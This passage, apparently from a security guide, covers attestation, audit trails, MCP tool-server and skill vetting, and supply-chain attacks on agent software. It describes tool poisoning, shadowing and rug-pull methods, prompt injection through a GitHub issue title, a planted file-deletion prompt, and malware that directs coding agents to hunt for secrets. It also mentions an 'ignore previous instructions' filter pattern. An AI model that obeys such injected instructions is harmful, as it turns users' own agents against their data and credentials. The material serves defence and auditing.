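Xie and colleagues replayed the router attacks described by Liu and colleagues, which change tool calls, substitute packages, act only under certain conditions, or steal credentials. All of them worked against an ordinary router, but none worked against AEGIS, where the host can't access the text it would need to change or copy. The designers ran these tests themselves, but the result follows from the architecture and doesn't depend on detecting attacks.

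The protection adds little delay. For a small request, the median added delay was 5.7 milliseconds, with 3.7 from relaying and 2.0 from the enclave and its checks. Opening a verified session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 for a 4 MB request, which matters for agents that resend the whole conversation at every step. Even if all 300 requests in a long session were 1 MB, the added delay would total about 16 seconds, while the model calls, at roughly a second each, would take about five minutes. The researchers measured these delays against a local stand-in for the provider, using a test image with a different measurement from the secured one. In separate runs with a real provider, the secured image added a median of 5.3 milliseconds before the first byte of the response and 19.5 before the first token.

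### Reviewing 851 lines

Step 2 requires somebody to read the code. The part of AEGIS that handles plain text is 851 lines in five files. By a broader count it is 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. Xie and colleagues tested whether a customer's own coding agent could do the review. They planted ten faults, each breaking one of the router's security rules, and gave the code to two agents. Claude Code found all ten, Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version.

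Ten faults are too few to establish a reliable detection rate, because an agent that catches only 74% of such faults would still have a 5% chance of finding all ten. The two that Codex missed were serious. One let the host control the model named in the request, which would allow the router to substitute a cheaper model, and the other was a mismatch between a destination's host and path. A malicious operator would try to hide its faults, and could keep revising the code until the same coding agents found nothing. Xie and colleagues describe the test as calibration and do not claim that it proves a review would be complete.

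If a coding agent does the review, as models did in Fu and colleagues' tests, it should connect directly to its provider. The sidecar also needs review, because a malicious one could skip every check. The customer should therefore not accept a ready-made copy from the operator. The 851 lines do not include the enclave toolkit, the base image or the compiler. Xie and colleagues pin these to fixed versions and expect the wider community to audit them once for everyone.

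### What the operator still learns

The formal guarantee in AEGIS takes the form of a guessing game. The operator knows two possible requests, *b*₀ and *b*₁, and the client sends one of them, chosen by a hidden coin toss β. The operator makes a guess β′, and the system is secure if

|Pr[β′ = β] − ½|

is negligible, which means that the operator does no better than chance. But the guarantee covers only pairs that look the same from outside. The operator still sees the length and timing of each request and response, the customer's credential, the chosen provider and account, and the token count. Two requests of different lengths fall outside the guarantee.

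Models usually stream their answers a few characters at a time, and other researchers have shown that the sizes of the encrypted pieces reveal the length of each token, which lets an attacker reconstruct some of the text. Xie and colleagues point out that a router's operator is better placed to do this than a distant eavesdropper, because it sees every connection and can use its own accounts to collect training examples. The enclave could pad the pieces to a fixed size, and the host couldn't turn this off, but the prototype doesn't do so. Any padding the provider adds is lost, because the enclave repackages the response.

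The operator also still controls billing. The enclave sends accurate token counts to the host, but the host can then change its records, so customers still need to compare their charges with the provider's count.

AEGIS depends on the model provider being honest, so its checks do not catch malicious tool calls that the provider inserts or that the model writes by itself. It also depends on sound hardware and on no certificate authority issuing a false certificate for the provider's address. It covers only the router, so the operator of a hosted agent platform, who runs the agent software itself, would still see everything.

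### Private Cloud Compute and Private Processing

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs the model itself inside the protected system. It handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple aimed to keep users' data from even its own staff. The phone asks for available servers and encrypts the request only to those whose attested measurements match a release in a public log. The load balancers cannot decrypt it. Apple also left remote login and general-purpose logging out of the servers' software, so an administrator has no ordinary way to look at a request during an outage.

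The design also makes it hard to target one person. An outside company's relay hides the phone's internet address, the request carries a single-use credential that does not identify the user, and only a few servers can read each request. An attacker who physically broke into one server would get a small share of requests but could not choose whose. To steer traffic by internet address, the attacker would have to take over both the relay and Apple's load balancer.

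Outsiders can check much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download the software for each release, run it in a virtual machine on a Mac, and modify it to investigate further. Researchers work mostly with compiled software, because Apple promised source code only for some security-critical parts. Apple publishes each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it, so phones may send data to software that no outsider has yet had a chance to inspect. Because the release is in the log, Apple cannot quietly withdraw it before researchers look at it.

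Apple makes the phone, the server and the software, so a user relies on one company for both the device and the cloud service. In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that components there that an attacker could use to extract user data must pass checks rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so an auditor should confirm which ones are in place.

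WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in April 2025, follows a similar plan for features such as message summaries. An outside relay hides the phone's address, and the app checks the server's attestation against a log kept by a third party before it sends any messages. Meta uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips instead of its own hardware. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the system in 2025 and published its report. Meta hired NCC Group, so the review would get a 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of auditor independence.

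In both systems, the company's own software on the phone performs the check, so ordinary users depend on researchers to notice if an update removes it. Buyers of a business service should ask whether they can verify the attestation with their own software instead.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation proves which code is running, but that code may still contain mistakes. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* described a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute, in which a crafted file path gives access to files outside the intended folder. The researcher who found it received $150,000. A release with such a flaw still passes attestation, because the check only compares the running software with the published version. The discovery supports Apple's approach, since an outsider looked for faults and had a reason to report one, but it also means that users had relied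 on flawed software.

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. If the system prompt, the list of tools or the model's name sits in a file that the program loads after it starts, the operator can change it without changing the measurement. An auditor should ask the operator for a list of everything that affects the agent's behaviour and check which items the measurement includes.

Tools are particularly hard to verify because agents acquire new ones while they run. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a company preprint, Zhou (2026) gives the example of an agent approved to write code and run unit tests that then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program has not changed and its credentials still work. Zhou proposes a certificate containing a hash of all the agent's tools, with their versions and permissions. A service grants access only while the hash of the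 agent's current tools matches the one in the certificate. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the tool's owner could still change what it does without changing the hash.

Zhou also describes a check that needs no special hardware. A verifier repeats some of the agent's recorded model calls with the same inputs and looks for different answers. If an operator substitutes a fraction ε of the calls, and the verifier always recognises a substitute, the chance of passing *n* randomly chosen checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Passing therefore limits ε, with confidence 1 − α, to

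ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*).

At 95% confidence, twenty clean checks rule out substitution rates above about 14%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. Models don't always repeat an answer exactly, though. Zhou found that the consistency of repeated answers varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models from seven providers, so the method works much better for some models than for others.

Physical attacks can also defeat the hardware's protections. In autumn 2025 researchers published three such attacks on enclaves, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which the attacker fits a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM redirected memory addresses with a board that cost less than $50, and it broke protections from both Intel and AMD. WireTap recorded the encrypted data passing to memory. Intel's server enclaves always encrypted a given value at a given address the same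 way, and the researchers used the repetitions to recover the secret key that signs attestations. TEE.fail extended this to newer memory and newer Intel and AMD designs, and also undermined the attestation of Nvidia graphics chips. Its equipment cost under $1,000. Intel and AMD responded that these products are not meant to resist physical attacks.

Losing a signing key is worse than a leak from one machine, because an attacker who has the key can sign an attestation for software running on an ordinary computer, and the client's cryptographic checks will all succeed. Attestation is therefore weakest against an operator that owns its servers and can open them. An operator that rents space in a large cloud company's data centre would need help from that company's staff, although the cloud company then becomes another party to trust. None of the three attacks targeted Amazon's enclaves, on which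 AEGIS runs. An auditor should find out where the machines are and who can physically reach them. Apple's ledger of approved Google machines and its rule requiring two vendors should make a single stolen key less useful.

### Responses signed by the provider

A provider could expose tampering by a router without any enclave if it signed its responses. Suppose the agent software sends a request *q* with a random number *n*, and the provider returns the response *r* with a signature

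σ = Sign(*H*(*q*), *H*(*r*), *n*, model, token counts).

The agent software recomputes the two hashes and checks the signature with the provider's public key. *H*(*r*) won't match if a router has changed a tool call, and *H*(*q*) won't match if it has added hidden instructions, because the provider answered a different request from the one the agent sent. The model name would reveal a substituted model, and the token counts would reveal a padded bill. Wu and colleagues could only estimate these through hundreds of test questions. The random number stops the router from replaying an old answer to the same request.

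A signature that covers only the response would be much weaker than one that also covers the request, because a router could change the question and return the provider's correctly signed answer to the altered version. Signing also fails if a router legitimately converts requests between providers' formats, since the hashes would differ even if the router changed nothing else. Agent software that receives answers in pieces would have to wait for the signature before running a tool call, unless the provider signed each call separately.

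A valid signature shows that the provider sent that response to that request. It doesn't show that the response is safe or stop a router from copying the request. On a hosted platform, the operator's own software would check the signatures, so users would benefit only if they or their auditor received the signed responses. An auditor could then compare what the model returned with what the platform did.

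No major provider is known to sign its responses, and Liu and colleagues had found none that did by April 2026. Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS to need no help from providers because each provider would have to opt into signing. Some gateways do sign responses. The similar open-source gateway that they compared with AEGIS runs in an enclave and signs hashes of the responses it delivers, but the client still has to trust the gateway's code to pass on the provider's answer correctly. Buyers with large contracts could ask providers for signatures, since the cryptography is ordinary and the main obstacle is that nobody has required them.

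### Records of what the agent did

An enclave or a signed response provides little evidence of what an agent did over a week of work, which is what an investigator usually wants to know. In an early solution from mobile-agent research, described by Jansen and Karygiannis, each server signs its own entry and includes a hash that ties it to all earlier entries and to the identity of the next server. A server cannot later change its entry without breaking the chain.

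Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, applies the same idea to AI agents. Like Syed's document, this is an individual's Internet-Draft and not a standard. It expires in February 2027, but it is detailed enough to show what such records can prove. Each record has the time, the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a hash of the previous record:

prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(JCS(record(*N* − 1)))

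where JCS is a fixed way of writing the data, so that everyone computes the same hash. The last record in a session contains a session hash that combines all the earlier ones. Records can also include signatures and timestamps from an outside service.

Only someone who holds an earlier hash can use the chain to detect a change. An operator that keeps the whole log can delete record 12, recompute every later hash and present a chain that passes all the checks. Signatures don't prevent this when the agent's signing key is on the operator's machine, a problem Yee described in 1997, because the operator can sign the new version too. Sharif therefore recommends storing session hashes in a separate append-only system. That system can serve as the outside witness in Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade 2 if the operator does not run it.

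The draft also covers when the platform writes a record. A record that the platform blocked a payment, if written afterwards, cannot show that a check took place before the money would have moved. Sharif requires the platform to record a refusal before the action would have run. For high-risk systems, Sharif also wants two records for every action that changes something outside the platform, one for the permission and one for the result. But the platform itself states in each record whether it was written before or after the action, so an auditor who doubts the operator needs an outside timestamp to confirm the order.

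Sharif recommends that a component other than the agent write the records in more sensitive deployments, reasoning that it has no incentive to leave anything out. This is true if another company runs the component. If the agent's operator runs it, the component is independent of the agent but not of the operator. Zhou's arrangement is better for disputes between companies, because both parties to an interaction sign the record and neither can rewrite it alone.

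Some other features of the format need an auditor's attention:

- Records contain hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the data, to protect privacy. The auditor can confirm that a document matches a record but cannot learn from the record what the agent sent, so the operator has to keep the originals elsewhere.
- To comply with a request to erase personal data, the operator can replace a record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, and the checking software then accepts the gap. A dishonest operator could erase an incriminating record the same way. The auditor should ask for the request behind each tombstone.
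- If the operator cuts off the last few records, the remaining chain is still valid. A closing record with a total count would reveal this, but the draft only recommends one. Sessions without a closing record deserve a closer look.

Sharif presents the format partly as a way to meet the EU AI Act's record-keeping duty for high-risk systems, and gives August 2026 as the date the duty takes effect. But an amendment in force since July moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A vendor that cites the law as a reason to adopt this particular format overstates the case, because no authority has adopted the draft.

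An auditor can test a platform's records with the same harmless tool server used for the MCP checks. The auditor runs a session with a known set of tool calls and collects the session hash from the operator the same day. Some weeks later, the auditor requests the session's full records, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the saved hash. A mismatch means the records have changed since the session, unless a tombstone accounts for it. If the hashes match, the auditor compares the records with the test server's own log to find any calls the operator left out from the start.

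## Vetting tool servers and skills

Even if a platform's own software passes every check, a tool server or skill written by a stranger can still harm its users. Many registries list whatever people submit. Vetting a tool server or skill differs from vetting ordinary software because the text that describes a tool can do as much damage as its code.

### How a description steers the agent

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) traces how four popular programs, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, handle tools. The agent software merges the tool descriptions from every connected server into one list, which the model uses to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. One sentence in one description can therefore affect anything the agent does in that session, including how it uses other servers' tools. An attacker needs no malicious code to do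 this, so a scanner that examines only code will miss the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Puts instructions for the model in a tool's own description | A calculator's description includes an instruction to send the title of the user's open document along with the numbers |
| Tool shadowing | Writes a description that changes how the model uses a different server's tool | The calculator's description includes a rule that every email must have the subject "Hello", and the agent's email tool starts sending them that way |
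| Name squatting | Publishes under a name that users will mistake for another | A stranger publishes "weather-mcp-server" next to the well-known "weather-mcp" |
| Later malicious update, or "rug pull" | Publishes an honest tool and changes it once people have approved it | Version 1 of the calculator only adds numbers, and version 2 also reports the user's time zone |

Shadowing is hard to spot afterwards. In the example, the calculator never runs, so the agent's record shows only an ordinary call to the email tool.

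Li and Gao tested poisoning with their own harmless servers, running each combination of program and model five times. In every trial, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a planted instruction to use the program's built-in tools. GPT-4o followed it in 20% to 80% of trials, depending on the program. Gemini sometimes flagged the instruction as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but still followed it. Five trials per combination are enough to show that the attack is possible but too few to estimate how often it would work, and newer models may resist it better.

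The programs' behaviour is a more lasting problem because it doesn't depend on the model. None of the four checked that a tool the model asked for was still available. Only Claude Desktop examined the inputs, and it sometimes displayed a refusal but ran the tool anyway. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran whichever came first in its list, even if the model had picked the other. Cursor's developers acknowledged this and classified it as a functional issue.

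### What two studies found in the registries

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. They analyzed four of the registries and extracted tools from about 31,000 listings, some of which pointed to the same code. They reported 833 vulnerable servers, about 2.7% of those listings, and 18 servers with suspicious descriptions. When they checked 41 of the 833 by hand, 37 were in fact vulnerable. In a vulnerable server, input from the model reaches a dangerous operation, such as running code, without validation. The flaw is usually the developer's mistake, but an attacker who can steer the model can exploit it.

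Most of the 18 suspicious descriptions belonged to demonstration servers, and five came from developers who had innocently told the model to call another tool. The study therefore gives little evidence that poisoned descriptions were common in mid-2025. However, its filter looked for variants of "ignore previous instructions" and for attention-grabbing labels, so it would have missed any politely worded instructions.

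The registries' ownership records were worse. Li and Gao found 212 dead listings whose GitHub account names anyone could register, and whoever did so could put a new server behind the old listing. Another 304 listings still worked only because GitHub redirected them from an owner's former account name, which a stranger could also claim. Nine developers had published their own GitHub access tokens in setup examples, and five of the tokens still worked.

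Package names were no more reliable. On npm, the researchers found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only by an affix such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server", and in about 81% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of those maintainers are probably honest, which makes a squatter hard to identify.

Servers that run on somebody else's machines are harder to study. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 remote servers from two registries and reached 76, of which 65 were on Cloudflare's network. Sohail measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

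HHI = Σ *s*ᵢ²

A single supplier scores 1, ten equal suppliers score 0.1, and anything above 0.25 counts as highly concentrated. The remote servers scored 0.736.

The sample inflates that score because 56 of the 76 servers came from Smithery, a commercial registry that hosts its listings under one domain. If all 56 are on Cloudflare's network, then 9 of the other 20 are too, and the index for those 20 is about 0.28, which is barely concentrated. Twenty servers are also too few to describe a market, and Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025.

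For vetting, the more important result is that 63 of the 76 servers required credentials to list their tools. Sohail could scan only seven and found nothing suspicious in them. A buyer usually has to open an account before reading a remote server's tool definitions, and clean results from public scans are almost no evidence about servers that require a login.

### Malicious skills and malicious updates

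OpenClaw is an agent that people connect to their email, messages and calendars, and its users share skills through a registry called ClawHub. According to OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto*, attackers published 28 malicious skills there on 27–29 January 2026 and 386 more from 31 January to 2 February. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones, 335 from a single campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

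The documentation for most of these skills asked the reader to install a fake prerequisite, a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners cannot open. Koi also found 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's command-line tool, and a later batch that posed as security scanners.

The counts of malicious skills overstate the number of attackers and don't measure the number of victims. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills that attackers published on ClawHub, and two accounts uploaded 81% of them. Koi gives no install figures. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installs of one look-alike skill, which was still available after the registry removed the original on 3 February.

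A larger campaign followed in July on skills.sh, a registry that Vercel runs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives its history:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registers a look-alike of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copies its source code |
| 5 July | The copied skills, still identical to the real ones, begin to collect installs |
| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions, and the leading skill reaches eighth place on the registry's trending list |
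| 13 and 20 July | The attacker publishes two packages with similar malware on PyPI, and outsiders report each within two hours |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and the code, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The skills' install counters totaled more than 1.7 million by the end, but one user may install several skills from the family, and Zenity does not know how many victims there were. The malicious version was available for 22 days, while the PyPI packages, which carried much the same malware, lasted only hours before somebody reported them. So the skill registry evidently lacked the scrutiny that PyPI gets from outside researchers.

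The attacker also hid the change by putting the harmful command in a separate setup guide, which the agent would open only if Paperclip was missing. The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. Some skills did not contain the command but referred the agent to another skill that led to it. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of names that somebody had reserved but left empty.

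Tool servers have also received malicious updates. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service, and its early releases worked as advertised. In September 2025, a new release began sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The tool still sent email, so its description did not need to change.

### What scanners catch and miss

Two 2026 studies measured how well skill scanners work. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they generated and confirmed in a sandbox, and on 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they treated as harmless. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues) tested fewer scanners, along with the team's own system, on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

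Most skills in a registry are harmless, so the false alarm rate matters a great deal. If a share *r* of skills is malicious, and a scanner flags a share *t* of the malicious ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then the share of its flags that are correct is

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

The last column of the table applies this formula with *r* = 1%.

| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Correct flags if 1% of skills are malicious |
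|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% | 2% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a small language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 67% | 1% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 8% | 9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules | Guo and colleagues | 36% | 10% | 4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 93% | 37% | 2% |
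| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 98% | 23% | 4% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Guo and colleagues | 29% | 2% | 12% |
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs | Guo and colleagues | 22% | 0.1% | 69% |

At that rate, a team that rejected everything Sentry's scanner flagged would reject about 24 harmless skills for each malicious one. VirusTotal almost never raises a false alarm but misses four in five malicious skills. A team could reasonably block whatever VirusTotal flags and use a more sensitive scanner to decide which skills a person should read first.

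The same Cisco scanner with fixed rules caught 91% in one study and 36% in the other. The difference probably comes from the samples and the counting rule, since Truong-Le and colleagues counted any single alert as a verdict of malicious. Guo and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about Sentry's 98.4%. Its summary describes the figure as the best scanner's result on malicious code and reports that the scanner did far worse on hidden instructions. But the detailed results show only 64 misses among all 3,944 skills, which is too few for performance on hidden instructions to have been far worse.

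Truong-Le and colleagues got their low false alarm rate mostly by running the skills in a sandbox. An agent works through each skill, skips anything dangerous and records what it skipped, and other models then judge the evidence. From the skills' content alone, the system caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and raised 21 false alarms. With the sandbox evidence it caught 63 and raised five, and adding the results of fixed rules brought the number caught to 68. The sandbox runs lasted at most five minutes, so a skill that waits for a particular date or project could run harmlessly throughout the test.

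Scanners that read only a tool server's advertised list do much worse against a tampered server. In tests reported by *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), Cisco's rule-based scanner flagged 15.9% of malicious sessions and 16.3% of harmless ones, no better than chance. It missed reworded instructions and could not detect changes to a server's code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a different tool that detected 367 of 491 poisoned samples. The tool's code analysis found none of seven deliberately vulnerable JavaScript servers, but running the servers in a sandbox exposed all seven.

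Scanners often disagree about which skills are malicious. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, and only 33 were flagged by all five. People also disagree. Reviewers for *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 359 flagged skills and could not reach a verdict on 121 of them, about a third. Many skills legitimately need to read credentials or run commands, and whether that is malicious depends on what the user expected.

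### Before connecting a server or skill

A reviewer should first establish who runs the server or wrote the skill. It is safest to start from the maker's own website and follow its link, instead of searching a registry by name. The reviewer should then open the linked code repository, check that the account is the one the maker names, and see how old the account is. The fake Paperclip account was nine days old when its skills turned malicious. Popularity is poor evidence, given the 1.7 million installs. These checks won't catch a project whose honest maintainer later sells it or loses control of the account.

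The next question is whether the server is local or remote. A local server usually runs with the user's permissions, but a reviewer can read its code and pin its version. A remote server cannot open files on the user's computer by itself, but its operator sees every input and can replace the code at any time. A remote server is a reasonable choice when its operator already holds the data, such as when an issue tracker's vendor also runs its tool server. For other sensitive data, it is better to run a copy of the server locally in a container. Some local servers only forward calls to a remote service, so the reviewer should watch the network traffic during a trial.

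The reviewer then lists the permissions and credentials that the server will receive. Each server should have its own narrow, short-lived credential. Skills are harder to limit because, as Unit 42 points out, nothing isolates them from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any session the agent has open. The practical option is to limit the agent itself, which should try new skills in a sandbox without real credentials. Narrow permissions don't prevent abuse within them. The attacker behind the postmark-mcp package needed only permission to send email, which the package required to do its job.

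Next comes reading the definitions. The reviewer should request the raw tool list with a test client, since some agent software displays only a server's name and status. Warning signs include:

- instructions about anything other than the tool's own job
- references to other tools
- inputs that the tool has no reason to need, such as a free-text note on a calculator
- invisible characters or hidden comments

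The reviewer of a skill has to open every file in the folder, follow every reference to another skill, and treat any command that downloads something as part of the skill. A reviewer who read only the main file would have missed the Paperclip attack.

Even a careful reviewer can miss attacks when reading tool definitions. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) found no single feature that marks a description as harmful, because harmfulness depends on the whole context. Definitions also don't include the text a server returns later. In Li and Gao's tests, instructions hidden in error messages worked more often than instructions in descriptions, and the programs did not display those messages to the user.

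### Pinning definitions and renewing approval

Pinning means accepting only one exact version of something, identified by its hash. For each tool *i* that the reviewer has approved, the agent software stores

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*C*(server, nameᵢ, descriptionᵢ, input formatᵢ))

with *C* and *H* as in OpenPort's approval hash. It also stores a hash of the complete list, so that it notices an added tool. The software should recompute the hashes every time it fetches the list. It cannot rely on the server to announce changes, because the MCP specification only recommends such notices.

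A local server needs a second pin on the package, with an exact version and hash, because the hash of a tool definition does not cover the code behind it. Li and Gao note that a common launch command for npm servers fetches the newest release at every start if the configuration specifies "latest", which would install a malicious update without anyone's involvement. For a skill, the pin should cover every file in the folder, but it will not cover anything the skill downloads while running.

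Pinning does not protect against a remote server that changes its behaviour without changing its description. Zhou's certificates have the same gap for closed-source tools. The options are to run a copy of the server locally, require attestation of its code, or limit what it receives and compare its results with an independent record. For an email tool, that record is the mail service's log, because a sent folder may not show a hidden recipient.

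Sohail proposes a transparency log of tool definitions, which even customers without accounts could inspect. The log would also not show how the tools behave.

When a hash does not match, the software should block the tool, show the old and new text side by side, and ask for approval again. A person should give that approval, since a poisoned description could persuade the agent to approve it. Vendors also reword descriptions for harmless reasons, and users who see a warning every week will soon approve changes without reading them. An organisation can reduce this risk by assigning one reviewer and batching updates.

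Waiting a week before accepting an update also helps when outsiders are watching the registry. The delay would have avoided both malicious PyPI packages in the Paperclip campaign, but not the skills, which went unreported for three weeks.

The agent software has to enforce all this, and buyers should not assume that it does. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on MCP by the party best placed to stop them, and finds that most existing defences concentrate on individual tools, with gaps in the agent software, the network connection and the registries. The changed-tool test from the MCP audit plan shows whether a particular platform asks for approval again when a tool changes.

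### Isolating servers and removing them

Running each server in its own container stops one from reading another's files and credentials, but it does not stop shadowing. The programs that Li and Gao tested ran a separate process for each server connection but merged all the descriptions into one list for the model. To prevent shadowing, the team has to keep an unvetted server out of any session that includes email, payments or other sensitive tools. The team can do this with separate agent profiles, each with only the servers needed for one kind of work, though this is somewhat less convenient.

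The reviewer should also connect two harmless test servers that offer a tool with the same name and confirm that the call goes to the server the model chose. Isolation fails when a task needs both a sensitive tool and an untrusted one. It can also fail if one session saves text to a shared file that another session reads later.

Removing a tool server takes more than deleting it from the settings. The team should revoke its credentials at the service that issued them, because a copied token keeps working after the server is removed. It should also start new conversations. Li and Gao found that after they removed a server, models still called tools listed in old conversations, and the agent software tried to run them. The calls failed, but the model could then choose a wrong tool instead.

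Some skills deliberately make lasting changes. Guo and colleagues describe one that added a command to the agent's settings so that every new session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if no one used the skill again. The reviewer should compare the agent's settings and startup commands with a copy saved before installation.

Removing a malicious skill from a registry doesn't delete the copies people have already installed. A team can find those copies on the day the malicious skill is announced if it keeps an inventory of installed skills and servers, with their hashes and the machines that hold them. Zenity advises treating the agent and its machine as compromised if the malicious code ran, and replacing every credential within reach if nobody can rule out that it ran.

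## How the software behind agents has been compromised

Checking who wrote a tool does not help if an attacker can publish under the author's name. In 2026, attackers did this to several packages that agent platforms depend on. Some victims have explained in detail what went wrong, so an auditor can look for the same weaknesses in a supplier's build pipeline.

Most of these projects keep their source code on GitHub and release it through a workflow, a series of automated jobs that ends with an upload to a registry. A code change or a developer's command starts the workflow. The upload needs a publishing token, which the pipeline either stores or creates for each release. Anyone who can run code in the job that has access to the token can copy it and publish to all the package's users.

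### Two forerunners in 2025

In July 2025 an outsider inserted a prompt into Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for the VS Code editor, instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker used a GitHub token that had more permissions than Amazon's build system needed. The extension had close to a million installs. Amazon said an error in the attacker's code stopped the instruction from running.

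A month later, attackers compromised Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. One of its workflows inserted the title of a pull request (a proposed change, which anyone can submit) into a script, and the attackers used this to get the npm publishing token. They then published malicious releases, which were available for about five hours. The malware stole credentials, and if it found a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI on the victim's machine, it used the agent to search for files worth stealing.

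### Cline's issue-triage agent

Cline is a coding agent that people install from npm or as an editor extension. In December 2025 its developers set up a workflow in which Claude read and sorted each new issue (bug report) on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow copied its title into Claude's prompt. Claude could also run commands.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could get from there to Cline's users:

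1. An issue title containing instructions leads the triage agent to run the attacker's code.
2. The triage job has no publishing tokens, but it can write to the build cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded files so that later jobs run faster.
3. Cline's nightly release job loads files from the same cache and runs whatever the attacker left there.
4. The release job holds the tokens for npm and for two extension marketplaces.

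Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after getting no useful reply. Cline removed the triage workflow within about an hour and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0, which also installed OpenClaw, the agent whose skill registry attackers had flooded a few weeks earlier. The release was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. Cline then published a clean version, revoked the right token and stopped using stored tokens for npm releases.

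OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the harm was small, but an attacker could have used the same token to deliver a credential stealer. The case also weakens the distinction between prompt injection and attacks from inside the platform, because an outsider who could only write text had a way to gain the publisher's powers.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The malicious releases of LiteLLM, the open-source router, began with a break-in at Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua had replaced some credentials after an earlier intrusion but missed others. On 19 March 2026, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the criminal group TeamPCP used aqua-bot, an automated Aqua account, to publish a poisoned Trivy release. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. A tag is a label that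 a maintainer can move to different code, so projects that referred to a redirected tag received the malicious version without changing anything.

LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three faults that turned this check into a way to compromise LiteLLM. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a reviewed version. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. The tokens for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries were permanent and stored in that environment. Fixing any one of these faults would have made the theft harder, and separating the scanner from the release secrets would probably have prevented it.

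The attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 stole credentials when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. Version 1.82.8, uploaded thirteen minutes later, added a startup file that ran the malware whenever any Python program started. LiteLLM's *Security Update* lists environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords among the targets.

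The startup file also led to the attack's discovery. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) explains that the file set off a "fork bomb" (processes multiplying uncontrollably), which crashed a machine at FutureSearch. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with the discovery, after the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the breach with spam and used a compromised maintainer account to close it. Without the crash, the malware might have stayed available much longer.

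Accounts of how long it was available disagree:

| Source | Time (UTC, 24 March) |
|---|---|
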